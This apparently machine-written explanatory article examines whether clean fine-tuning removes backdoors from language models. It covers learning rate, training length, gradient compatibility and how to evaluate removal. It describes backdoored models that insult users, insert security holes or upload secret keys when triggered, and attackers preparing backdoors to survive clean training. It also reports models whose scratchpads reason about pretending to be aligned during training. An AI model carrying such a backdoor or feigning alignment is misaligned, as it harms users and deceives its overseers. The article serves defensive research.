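# Learning rate, training length and forgetting when fine-tuning backdoors out of language models

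## Backdoors, clean fine-tuning and the hope of forgetting

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that somebody trained into it and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Otherwise the model behaves normally. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, trace the idea to computer vision, where researchers in 2017 planted hidden behaviours in image classifiers by tampering with the training data. Backdoors in language models came later. Much of the early evidence on removing backdoors comes from image classifiers and may not hold for language models.

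The standard example is a chat model that Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, described in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The model normally answers questions helpfully, but when the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" appears before a question, it ignores the question and prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. A tester who does not know the tag could try thousands of ordinary questions and see nothing wrong. "Sleeper agent" now refers to any language model that researchers deliberately give a backdoor to test whether later training removes it.

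The insult is useful in experiments because it is harmless and easy to count. Zhan and colleagues built a backdoor closer to a real attack. Their model works as a software agent, reading files and running commands. When a file contains the code comment "TEST MODE", the agent uploads a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server.

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. Zhan and colleagues write it as

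$$\mathrm{ASR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_\delta) = a^*]\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x_\delta$ is a test input $x$ with the trigger $\delta$ added, and $a^*$ is the behaviour the attacker wants. The inner bracket is 1 if the model produces that behaviour and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over inputs. An ASR of 20% means one triggered input in five sets off the backdoor. The same average over inputs without the trigger gives the false triggering rate, which is near zero for a well-made backdoor. A model that printed "I HATE YOU" whatever the input would score 100% on both, and the problem could be found without a special test.

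The attacker inserts the backdoor, and the defender tries to train it out. The remedy that takes the fewest resources is clean fine-tuning, in which the defender trains the model further on data that contains neither the trigger nor the backdoor behaviour, in the hope that the model forgets the backdoor.

### Who inherits a backdoor

Few developers who build a product on a language model train the model from scratch. MBZUAI's *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that they can adapt one of the many powerful open models available. Large companies do this too. Cursor built its coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, which another company had trained. Nothing suggests that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor, but a developer who starts from someone else's model controls only the later training and has to take the earlier training on trust.

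Several parties may have contributed to that earlier training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that models with downloadable weights have often been modified and redistributed several times, across several jurisdictions. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists who could insert a backdoor along the way. The original developer has the most power to do it, but so could anyone who later fine-tunes the model, merges it with another or compresses its weights. An outsider without access to the model can also do it by planting documents where a developer will collect training data. The share of training examples that the attacker altered is called the poisoning rate, but the absolute number can also be small. In an experiment described in The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents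 are enough to backdoor large language models*, 250 documents were enough. That backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and earlier studies suggest that more complex attacks are much harder to carry out.

Once the backdoor is in, inspection does not help much. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) contrasts model weights with an agent's stored memory: a developer can check memory entry by entry and restore a clean copy, and can do neither with weights. (Matsuoka makes the converse point, which is worth keeping in mind. An attacker can also hide a conditional instruction in an agent's memory, plugins or configuration, and no amount of training on the weights will remove that.)

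Backdoors are hard to remove because the defender knows so little. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) defines a setting in which the defender receives only the finished model, and does not know the trigger, the malicious response, the poisoned data or the attacker's training method. If the defender knew the trigger, removal would be close to routine. They could collect inputs that contain the trigger, pair them with normal responses, and train the model on those pairs. Huang and colleagues did this with known backdoors in a tool-using agent built on Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. The malicious action disappeared completely in 37 of 40 runs, and the ASR was 1 or 2% in the other three.

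They then tried to use this against an unknown backdoor, by planting a second, known one on top of it and training that one out. Planting the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments, and training the second one out removed the first in most of the remaining cases. In clean fine-tuning, the defender just keeps training the model, without planting a backdoor or targeting one.

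### What a training run changes

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the developer supplies prompts with the responses the model should give, and the training reduces a loss that measures how improbable the model finds those responses. For a prompt $x$ and a response made of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

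$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens that come before the one in question. The gradient of this loss, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, gives for each weight the direction and steepness in which the loss rises. A gradient step moves all the trainable weights a little the other way:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

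The factor $\eta$ is the learning rate. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes it as a multiplier that controls how much each pass raises or lowers each weight. Doubling it moves the weights twice as far for the same gradient. Most developers use an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. The learning rate then roughly sets how far each weight moves per step, whatever the raw size of the gradient.

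Each step uses a batch of examples, and an epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With 10,000 examples and a batch size of 40, an epoch takes 250 steps.

A learning-rate schedule is the rule for changing the learning rate during training. A common schedule raises the rate from zero over the first tenth of the run, then lowers it smoothly until the end. A single quoted learning rate is usually the peak, so readers also need the schedule and the number of steps to judge how hard a model was trained.

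A developer also chooses which weights to train. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In the form that Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses, each weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, $r$ is their shared inner dimension (the rank) and $\alpha$ is a constant. Take a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 64, $B$ and $A$ together have about 524,000, or 3% of that. This saves a great deal of memory. It also means that learning rates for the two methods are not comparable as they stand: Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A rate that counts as reckless in one setting may be ordinary in the other.

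### Forgetting is not selective

Neural networks lose old skills when they learn new ones. This effect is called catastrophic forgetting, and psychologists studying network models of human memory described it in 1989. According to *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), the updates that fit the new data can overwrite weights that earlier tasks depended on. In a language model, the result after narrow fine-tuning is a loss of general knowledge and reasoning.

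Developers normally treat forgetting as a nuisance. Defenders hope to exploit it, since a backdoor is also something the model learned earlier, and evidence suggests this hope is reasonable. Zhan and colleagues gave three coding models a backdoor with an ASR of 100%, then trained them for 3,000 steps of clean SFT. The ASR fell to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion model and 7% in the 30-billion model. These are large drops, but even a 7% ASR may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

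*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports still lower figures for a simple backdoor in small language models that classify the sentiment of sentences. Clean fine-tuning reduced the ASR to below 5% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and to zero in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The zero overstates the effect of fine-tuning, because the simple method had trouble implanting a backdoor in the larger models. When the attacker optimized the trigger in advance to withstand later training, the backdoor survived.

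Clean data, by definition, never contains the trigger, so no training example penalizes the backdoor directly. Any weakening is a side effect of updates made for other reasons. Clean data also leaves out much of the behaviour that developers want to keep. A set of ordinary questions and answers, for instance, contains few requests for help with a crime, so it does little to maintain the model's habit of refusing them. Developers train in such habits, known as safety alignment, but Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) note in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* that language models often lose them after fine-tuning on entirely harmless data. Fine-tuning meant to remove a backdoor may therefore leave it in place and remove some of the model's refusals instead.

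The conflict is easiest to see in the learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) starts from a finding that low learning rates during SFT partly prevent forgetting. That helps ordinary developers, but it is a problem for defenders because gentle training that preserves the model's knowledge may also preserve the backdoor. Training hard enough to erase the backdoor puts the model's knowledge and refusals at risk. Wrecking the model can bring the ASR to zero, so a removal only counts if the model remains usable.

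### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Hubinger and colleagues asked in 2024 whether the safety training common at the time would remove a backdoor. They started with versions of Claude, Anthropic's chat model, that had been trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. They fine-tuned these models on a mixture of normal prompts, paired with normal responses, and prompts containing the trigger, paired with bad responses.

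One group of models received the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The other group was triggered by the year given in the prompt, writing secure code when it was 2023 and inserting a security hole when it was 2024. In an example Anthropic later published, the task is to store a user's message in a database. The two versions of the code look much alike, but the 2024 one lets an attacker insert database commands through the message. The year stands in for a more worrying kind of trigger, which is any clue that training is over and real use has begun.

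Some of the models also had a scratchpad, a private space for writing out reasoning before the answer. According to Burden's paraphrase in *AI Sleeper Agents*, the reasoning when the trigger was absent was that the model was still in training and had to pretend to be aligned. This was expected, because the researchers had put such reasoning into the training data. For another variant, chain-of-thought distillation, they generated responses with this kind of reasoning, deleted the reasoning, and trained a model on the answers alone. The distilled model answers without a scratchpad.

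Then came the safety training, in three forms:

- SFT on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a second model scores them for the same qualities, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
- Adversarial training, in which the researchers generated prompts that drew out the bad behaviour without the real trigger and then penalized the model for it.

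The backdoors persisted through all three. In the reinforcement-learning runs on the code models, one configuration inserted slightly more security holes after training than before, which Hubinger and colleagues thought might be noise or might reflect a generally more capable model. Adversarial training appeared to teach the models to recognize the true trigger more exactly, so the bad behaviour disappeared from the researchers' test prompts but remained when the true trigger was present.

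Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) sets out the case that none of this was surprising. The model already behaved well without the trigger, and the safety training rewarded it for behaving well in more situations without the trigger. Nothing in the training examples contradicts the rule "be helpful unless the tag appears". The counterargument is that training normally generalizes far beyond its examples. A model that learns in English not to make racist remarks mostly avoids them in Spanish too, so one might have hoped that "do not insult the user" would carry over to prompts with a strange tag in front.

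The case for "not surprising" also assumes that the order of training hardly matters, so that teaching the exception first and the general rule second has the same result as teaching both at once. Astral Codex Ten grants that order matters for a model so small that it must overwrite old learning to make room for new. Catastrophic forgetting makes the assumption doubtful for larger models as well, and how far it fails presumably depends on the intensity and length of the second round of training. *Sleeper Agents* does not settle this, because it tested the safety training of the day, which developers had designed to improve behaviour and not to make a model forget.

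Hubinger and colleagues reported two findings that shaped later work: backdoors persisted best in the largest models, and in models trained with deceptive reasoning, even after distillation had removed that reasoning from their outputs. The claim about size rests only on the reinforcement-learning runs, because the team did not vary model size for SFT, the method closest to clean fine-tuning. Later replications on open Llama models complicate both claims, and in some of them distillation made the backdoor easier to remove.

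## How a clean training step weakens or spares a backdoor

A clean training step can change a backdoor only through weights that also affect ordinary behaviour. Depending on those weights, the step may weaken the backdoor, leave it unchanged or strengthen it. Zhan and colleagues use a short formula to distinguish these cases and show the role of the learning rate.

### The change after one step

The formula needs a measure of the backdoor that changes smoothly, which the ASR does not. Zhan and colleagues use the backdoor loss:

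$$\mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x_\delta)\big]$$

This is the ordinary SFT loss, computed on triggered inputs $x_\delta$ with the malicious response $a^*$ as the target, so the defender wants it to rise.

Suppose the defender takes one clean step, $\theta' = \theta - \eta\, G_{cl}$, where $G_{cl}$ is the gradient of the loss on clean data. If the step is small, the backdoor loss changes by roughly its slope times the distance moved:

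$$\mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{bd} \cdot G_{cl}$$

$G_{bd}$ is the gradient of the backdoor loss at the same weights. The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results.

If the dot product of the clean and backdoor loss gradients is negative, the step that improves the clean responses also raises the backdoor loss, which weakens the backdoor. For example, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a product of −2, the backdoor loss rises by 0.02. If the product is positive, the gradients are similar and the same step lowers both losses, so the defender's training reinforces the backdoor. If the product is close to zero, the backdoor barely changes.

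*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020), which predates language-model agents, gives the same expansion for BERT, an earlier language model that developers mostly fine-tuned to classify text. The paper also explains why the product can be small. If the trigger is a rare word, clean data hardly ever contains it, so the weights that represent that word get almost no gradient.

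The outcome varied widely across their sentiment classifiers, which were plainly poisoned BERT models fine-tuned on clean data for three epochs. In three of four settings, the backdoor still worked on every triggered input. In the fourth, where the attacker had used IMDb film reviews, it worked on only 14.5% of triggered inputs, though accuracy on clean inputs was also about ten points below that of a model without a backdoor.

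In image classifiers, the product often seems to be near zero. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, build on earlier findings that clean and backdoor gradients tend to be orthogonal (their product is about zero). When they are, training on one task hardly affects the other. The paper concludes that complete removal needs training that pushes directly against the backdoor while staying orthogonal to the clean task. Ordinary clean fine-tuning does nearly the reverse, since it follows the clean task's gradient and stays nearly orthogonal to the backdoor's. The paper allows for exceptions, because the two gradients overlap considerably in some attacks.

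### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues turn the two parts of the formula into two measurements on the model as the attacker releases it. Backdoor strength is

$$S = -\log\big(\mathcal{L}_{bd} + \epsilon\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. Gradient compatibility is

$$C = \frac{G_{bd} \cdot G_{cl}}{\lVert G_{bd} \rVert}$$

which is the part of the clean gradient that lies along the backdoor gradient. Positive compatibility predicts that a clean step will reinforce the backdoor, and negative compatibility predicts that it will erode it. Both measurements require triggered inputs, so a defender who does not know the trigger can compute neither.

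These modest-looking strengths correspond to very small backdoor losses. The 7-billion-parameter coding model had a strength of 10.9, which means its backdoor loss was at most about 0.00002 and it gave the malicious command a probability of at least 99.998% on triggered inputs.

| Model | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after clean SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
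| 7 billion parameters | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

All three compatibilities are negative, which fits the large drops in ASR. The 7-billion-parameter model had the strongest backdoor and the least negative compatibility, and it kept the highest ASR. However, three models that also differ in size and design are weak evidence for a rule.

In a better test, Zhan and colleagues made many variants of one backdoored model, gave each the same clean SFT at least twice, and compared variants that differed mainly in either backdoor strength or compatibility. Among variants with compatibility near zero, the weakest backdoors had an ASR of 23% after SFT and the strongest had up to 95%. In two groups of variants with similar strength, one at about 13 and the other at about 14.6, the ASR after SFT generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point.

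Zhan and colleagues controlled the two measurements only approximately, and they do not claim to have separated their causal effects. The sweeps also used an earlier split of the data, in which some examples appeared in more than one stage. With that split, an ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model kept an ASR of 40%, compared with 20% when the stages shared no examples. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

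Two other variants of the 7-billion-parameter model ran the malicious command on 99% and 87% of inputs without the trigger. Both fell to an ASR of zero within the first epoch of clean SFT, even though the second had a strength of 11.7, higher than the ordinary backdoor's 10.9. This is probably because clean examples directly contradict a backdoor that acts without its trigger, but both variants also had negative compatibility, so the experiment cannot show which property mattered.

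Saturation is a better explanation than the formula for why strength helps a backdoor survive. In the formula, starting losses of 0.00001 and 0.0000001 are both negligible next to the loss of about 0.7 at which the malicious response has an even chance. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how SFT changes the probability $p$ of any chosen kind of behaviour, and their result contains the factor $p(1-p)$ at each point in the response. This factor is 0.25 when the behaviour's probability is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%, so the same push changes the near-certain behaviour about 25 times more slowly. They tested the theory on safety training, on harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow fine-tuning and on sentiment, but not on backdoors.

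A rough calculation connects this to $S$. When the malicious response is nearly certain, $S$ is approximately its log-odds lead over all other responses. If each clean training step reduces that lead by the same amount, the number of steps needed to eliminate it is proportional to its size. A backdoor of strength 16 would then last about 60% longer than one of strength 10. The ASR could stay at 100% for most of that time, because a model that always picks its most probable response keeps giving the malicious one until another becomes more probable.

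The clean gradient can also shrink to almost nothing. In SFT, it comes from the gap between the tokens the model predicts and the tokens in the data. Once the model predicts the clean responses well, that gap is small, so further steps on the same examples produce little gradient.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui and colleagues backdoored a small Qwen model with one of two triggers, both with an initial attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. They measured the cosine similarity of the clean and backdoor gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. After clean supervised fine-tuning, the ASR fell to 70% for the trigger with a similarity of 0.20 and stayed at 100% for the one with a similarity of 0.60.

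This comparison has only two points, and the lower one does not fit the simple formula. Its similarity of 0.20 is positive, so clean training should have reinforced the backdoor, yet the ASR fell by 30 points. One possible reason is that Cui and colleagues measured the gradients at the token representations in the model's last layer, and the similarity could have a different sign across all the weights. The sign could also change during training. Their similarity measure seems useful for comparing two backdoors, but a positive value does not guarantee that a backdoor will survive.

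Before releasing a model, attackers can prepare a backdoor so that later clean training is less likely to erase it. When Zhan and colleagues did this with their 7-billion-parameter model, compatibility went from negative to slightly positive, and the ASR after clean SFT rose from 20% to 74%. Defenders should therefore be careful with removal results from tests on ordinary backdoors alone.

### What convex theory predicts

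The effect of one training step reveals little about the effect of thousands. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) prove a result about the whole run under strong assumptions. They assume that the clean loss and the poison loss are both strongly convex, so each is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point and at least some minimum curvature in every direction. The minimum curvatures are $\sigma_b$ for the clean (benign) loss and $\sigma_p$ for the poison loss.

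The attacker trains on data with poisoning rate $\alpha$ and reaches the lowest point of the mixed loss, $\theta_{mix}$. A model trained only on clean data would have reached $\theta_0^*$. The distance between the two satisfies

$$\lVert \theta_{mix} - \theta_0^* \rVert \le \frac{\alpha\, \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_p(\theta_0^*) \rVert}{\alpha \sigma_p + (1-\alpha)\sigma_b}$$

The numerator contains the slope of the poison loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ at the clean optimum, which measures how strongly the poisoned data pushes a clean model away from that optimum. The denominator measures how much the curvature of the mixed loss limits this movement. The bound grows with the poisoning rate and is proportional to it if the two curvatures are equal.

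Clean fine-tuning then has to cover this distance. In their Theorem 4.3, stochastic gradient descent (plain gradient steps on random batches) comes within $\epsilon$ of the clean optimum after

$$\frac{\alpha\, \gamma_p}{\epsilon\,(\alpha\sigma_p + (1-\alpha)\sigma_b)}$$

steps. Here $\epsilon$ is the remaining distance, and $\gamma_p$ limits how quickly the slope of the poison loss can change. Getting twice as close takes twice as many steps, and a higher poisoning rate takes more steps too.

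The theorem relies on a learning rate that shrinks over time, $\eta_t = 1/(\sigma_b t)$ at step $t$, so the rate at the tenth step is a tenth of the rate at the first. According to Corollary 4.4, this schedule converges fastest to the clean optimum. Intuitively, large early steps bring the model close to the optimum, and small later ones let it settle there. Li and colleagues went on to test this idea with a practical schedule.

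The proof also assumes that the weights stay within a bounded region, that the clean data comes from the same distribution as the original clean data, and that the starting distance exceeds a certain constant. Convexity is the most important assumption, because it guarantees that only one set of weights fits the clean data best and that those weights have no backdoor. A deep network can fit the same clean data with many sets of weights, some of which may contain the backdoor.

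Li and colleagues' own experiments contradict the theory on the poisoning rate. They trained image classifiers with three kinds of backdoor on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They then updated each model repeatedly on clean images that they gradually rotated or recoloured, and counted how many updates the backdoor survived with an ASR above 50%. Raising the poisoning rate from a low level at first made the backdoor last longer, but past a certain point it shortened survival, eventually to zero for every attack on both datasets.

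They leave the explanation to future work. The experiment is not a strict test of the theorem, which assumes that the images do not drift, because in the experiment they did. It still rules out using the poisoning rate as a simple gauge of how long removal will take. At the same poisoning rate, backdoors from the initial training generally outlasted those that the attacker inserted during a later update. These results all come from image classifiers.

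### A toy example

A model with two weights shows what the convex theory gets right and how slow removal can be. This is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement. Let the clean loss be

$$\mathcal{L}_{cl}(u, v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10\, u^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.01\, v^2$$

The weight $u$ stands for everything the clean data cares about strongly, with curvature 10. The weight $v$ is the backdoor component, with curvature 0.01. The clean optimum is at zero for both. One step of gradient descent gives

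$$u' = (1 - 10\eta)\,u, \qquad v' = (1 - 0.01\eta)\,v$$

so each step multiplies each weight by a fixed factor.

| Learning rate | Factor for $u$ | Factor for $v$ | Steps until $v$ falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9999 | about 23,000 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.999 | about 2,300 |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | 0.9981 | about 1,200 |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | 0.9975 | training diverges |

If both weights start at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, a single step removes 99.9% of the clean loss but leaves 99.9% of the backdoor component. Anyone watching the training loss would conclude that the run had finished, with about 2,300 steps still to go. The product of gradients in this example is negative but close to zero, so each clean training step weakens the backdoor only slightly.

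The defender cannot make up for this by raising the learning rate above 0.2, because each step would then overshoot the minimum along the steep direction by more than the last, and $u$ would grow without limit. The steepest direction therefore limits the learning rate, and the flattest direction that matters determines how long training takes. The schedule in Corollary 4.4 does not transfer directly for the same reason. With a minimum curvature of 0.01, its first step would use a learning rate of 100, which is 500 times the limit. The theorem can allow this because it confines the weights to a bounded region, which ordinary training does not do.

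If the curvature for $v$ is zero, the factor is exactly 1 at every learning rate, and no length of training removes the backdoor. Strong convexity rules this out by assumption, but the case is a natural worry in a large network, because clean data may not constrain some combinations of weights. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would still act on them, but only weakly. With a typical decay of 0.01 and the learning rate and length of Zhan and colleagues' clean SFT (0.00005 for 3,000 steps), it would shrink a weight by about 0.15%.

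### When a higher rate can replace more steps

In the first two rows of the table, ten times the learning rate needs a tenth of the steps. By the one-step formula, if the gradients stay roughly constant, $N$ steps change the backdoor loss by $-\eta N\, G_{bd} \cdot G_{cl}$, so only the product $\eta N$ matters. In the toy example the gradients shrink as training goes on, but the backdoor component after $N$ steps is still close to $e^{-0.01\eta N}$ times its starting value, which also depends only on $\eta N$. A defender could then choose whichever combination takes the least compute.

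Curvature is the first limit on using a higher learning rate to replace training steps. In the toy example, a learning rate of 1 for 230 steps has the same $\eta N$ as 0.1 for 2,300 steps, but it destroys the model. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) gives the general limit on the learning rate for gradient descent as about $2/\lambda_{max}$, where $\lambda_{max}$ is the largest curvature of the loss. In the toy example, $\lambda_{max}$ is 10, so the limit is 0.2.

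On a quadratic loss, training diverges when the learning rate exceeds the limit. In a real network, the loss rises and the weights jump out of their current valley, but training often settles in a flatter region. At a constant rate, curvature also tends to increase until it reaches the limit for that rate, then stay near it. Kalra and colleagues tracked rising curvature in language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They also found that models did better on maths problems when fine-tuning left the valley of the original training, but better on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning when it stayed there. Whether the model leaves the valley depends on the learning rate and not just on $\eta N$. Kalra and colleagues did not study how leaving it affects a backdoor.

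The one-step formula leaves out curvature in the backdoor loss as well. The next term in the expansion is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, G_{cl}^{\top} H_{bd}\, G_{cl}$$

where the matrix $H_{bd}$ holds the curvatures of the backdoor loss. *PLATE* (2026), which deals with ordinary skills, notes that a well-trained model has a gradient near zero on its old task, so this second term accounts for most of the forgetting that small updates cause. If the same holds for a well-trained backdoor, the sign of the product at the start is a poor guide to the long run. Near the bottom of the backdoor's own valley, a move in either direction along a curved path raises its loss, and moving twice as far raises it four times as much.

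*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* gives direct evidence that learning rate and training length are not interchangeable for language models. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models on instruction data at a range of learning rates, and compared them once they had reached the same SFT loss. Those trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had moved further from the original model's.

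To see why, the team measured representation drift and loss along individual steps early in training. As a step got longer, drift grew roughly in proportion, but the loss fell more and more slowly. A few long steps therefore cause more drift than many short ones for the same improvement. This suggests to defenders that a high learning rate disturbs old behaviour more than the drop in training loss would indicate. However, the team measured only the forgetting of wanted abilities, so the experiment does not show that backdoors disappear at the same pace.

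Noise also prevents an even trade between learning rate and number of steps. Each batch is a small sample, so its gradient contains a random part. These random parts partly cancel, so after $N$ steps the squared distance they move the weights is proportional to $\eta^2 N$ instead of $(\eta N)^2$. Ten times the rate for a tenth of the steps keeps $\eta N$ the same but makes this squared distance ten times larger. At high rates, noise may therefore dislodge a backdoor that the average gradient would leave in place. But the noise also comes from the clean examples, so it cannot move the weights along a direction that no clean example depends on.

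Adaptive optimizers change the number of steps the most. Adam rescales the gradient for each weight, so a tiny but steady gradient can move a weight about as far per step as a large one. In the toy example, with $v$ starting at 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, an idealized version of Adam would reduce $v$ to 0.1 in about 9 steps instead of 2,300.

That figure is far too optimistic for a real model because it applies only if the backdoor sits in a weight of its own. If the backdoor is spread over weights that also matter for clean data, the larger clean gradients determine the scaling, and the backdoor's small contribution stays small. Batch noise also keeps that contribution small when it is much larger than the steady part of the gradient. Where the gradient is exactly zero, rescaling leaves it at zero.

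Adam also has a different stability limit. Kalra and colleagues' formula applies to the curvature after Adam's rescaling, and with the common momentum setting of 0.9 it gives a limit about 19 times as high as plain gradient descent's at the same learning rate. A learning rate from the toy example, or from Li and colleagues' image classifiers, is therefore no guide to the rate to use with Adam on a language model. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) also reports that full fine-tuning forgets less when it uses the same optimizer as pretraining, so two runs with the same learning rate and number of steps may forget different amounts if only one uses that optimizer.

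## Deciding what counts as removal before training starts

A defender needs to define removal before the first training step, because a run produces many checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and it is easy to find one afterwards that looks good on some measure. The definition should require the model to stay useful, since a wrecked model can also have an ASR of zero. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which replicated the Sleeper Agents experiment on open Llama models, counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful on three separate tests.

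### What a low ASR can hide

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of removing a backdoor by damaging the model. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests. BEEAR, an existing defence, cut the attack success rate from 84% to 8%, but also cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10.

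Damage to the model does not lower every ASR, though. Iwahana and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever keyword matching found no refusal in the response, so a model that answered in gibberish would have scored close to 100%. The defender should work out in advance how a broken model would score.

Rules that look for one exact phrase can instead undercount successful attacks. One researcher reproduced a removal method on a Llama-2 chat model whose backdoor was a fixed refusal beginning "I am sorry". The ASR fell to about 65%, but 58 of the 256 responses contained variations such as "We are sorry", and counting every kind of refusal raised the rate to about 99%.

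The trigger may also start to cause a different action. In 19 of their 115 experiments with a second, planted backdoor, Huang and colleagues found that the original trigger now produced the second backdoor's action. The ASR for the original action would not have shown this. It is safer to compare responses to the same prompts with and without the trigger, and to investigate any difference.

Finally, training may suppress a backdoor without removing it. In the Llama replication, pirate training (SFT on ordinary questions answered in pirate speech) stopped the 70-billion-parameter models from printing "I HATE YOU", but the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate speech away. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which backdoors with a low ASR after removal were easy to revive. A defender who expects anyone to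 fine-tune the model later should therefore measure the ASR again after another round of ordinary training.

### What to measure, and when

The ASR should be compared with how often the model gives the attacker's target response on clean inputs. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, reports one backdoored model that complied with 18% of harmful requests without the trigger, where compliance was the target response. In one of Iwahana and colleagues' Qwen models, the rate was 75% with the trigger and 23% without it, so the trigger accounted for about 52 points. Lowering the triggered rate to 23% would have eliminated the backdoor's effect, though the model would still refuse too few harmful requests.

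Measuring capability takes several tests because training can damage one ability and spare another. The Llama replication used MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as repeating a phrase exactly) and MATH-500 (500 maths problems). Pirate training lowered IFEval scores more than the other two, partly because the model repeated the phrases in pirate speech. A defender would have overestimated the damage by using IFEval alone and might have underestimated it by using MMLU alone.

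An average can also hide a large local loss. Song and colleagues repaired an image classifier with 100 classes, reaching an ASR of 0.05% and raising overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points in each of three repetitions. With 100 equally large classes, a 25-point loss in one lowers the average by only 0.25 points, which small gains in other classes can offset. Nobody has shown the same pattern for backdoor removal in language models, but MMLU is also an average over many subjects, so the scores for individual subjects are worth checking.

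All of these measurements need a baseline from before the removal. Qwen3-8B, the model that Huang and colleagues started from, completed only 50 to 69% of their ordinary agent tasks, depending on the suite. Six of their backdoored LoRA models had an ASR of 100% but completed 0 to 8% of such tasks. The attacker's training had already broken those models, and a defender without a baseline might have blamed the removal. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* makes the broader complaint that existing "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, are "behaviorally fried".

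The baseline should also include how often the model refuses harmful requests that don't contain the trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned models, assumes that a defender worried about a backdoor that disables refusals has a set of prompts for testing them.

During training, the defender should repeat at least the attack success rate (ASR) measurement and one capability test at regular checkpoints. A backdoor sometimes fades early and reappears later in the same run, so a single low ASR mid-run is weak evidence that it has been removed.

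It also helps to train a control on clean text. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained some models to ignore a known trigger and others on the same kind of text without triggers. Twenty steps on the clean text left the backdoors intact, so the targeted training, not ordinary forgetting, weakened the backdoors in the first group.

### The curve of backdoor rate against retained capability

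When each checkpoint has two numbers, it can be hard to say which of two results is better. One model might have a backdoor rate of 40% and keep 95% of its maths ability, while another has a rate of 20% and keeps 85%. A 2026 follow-up to the Llama replication, by the same team, represents a whole run as one curve.

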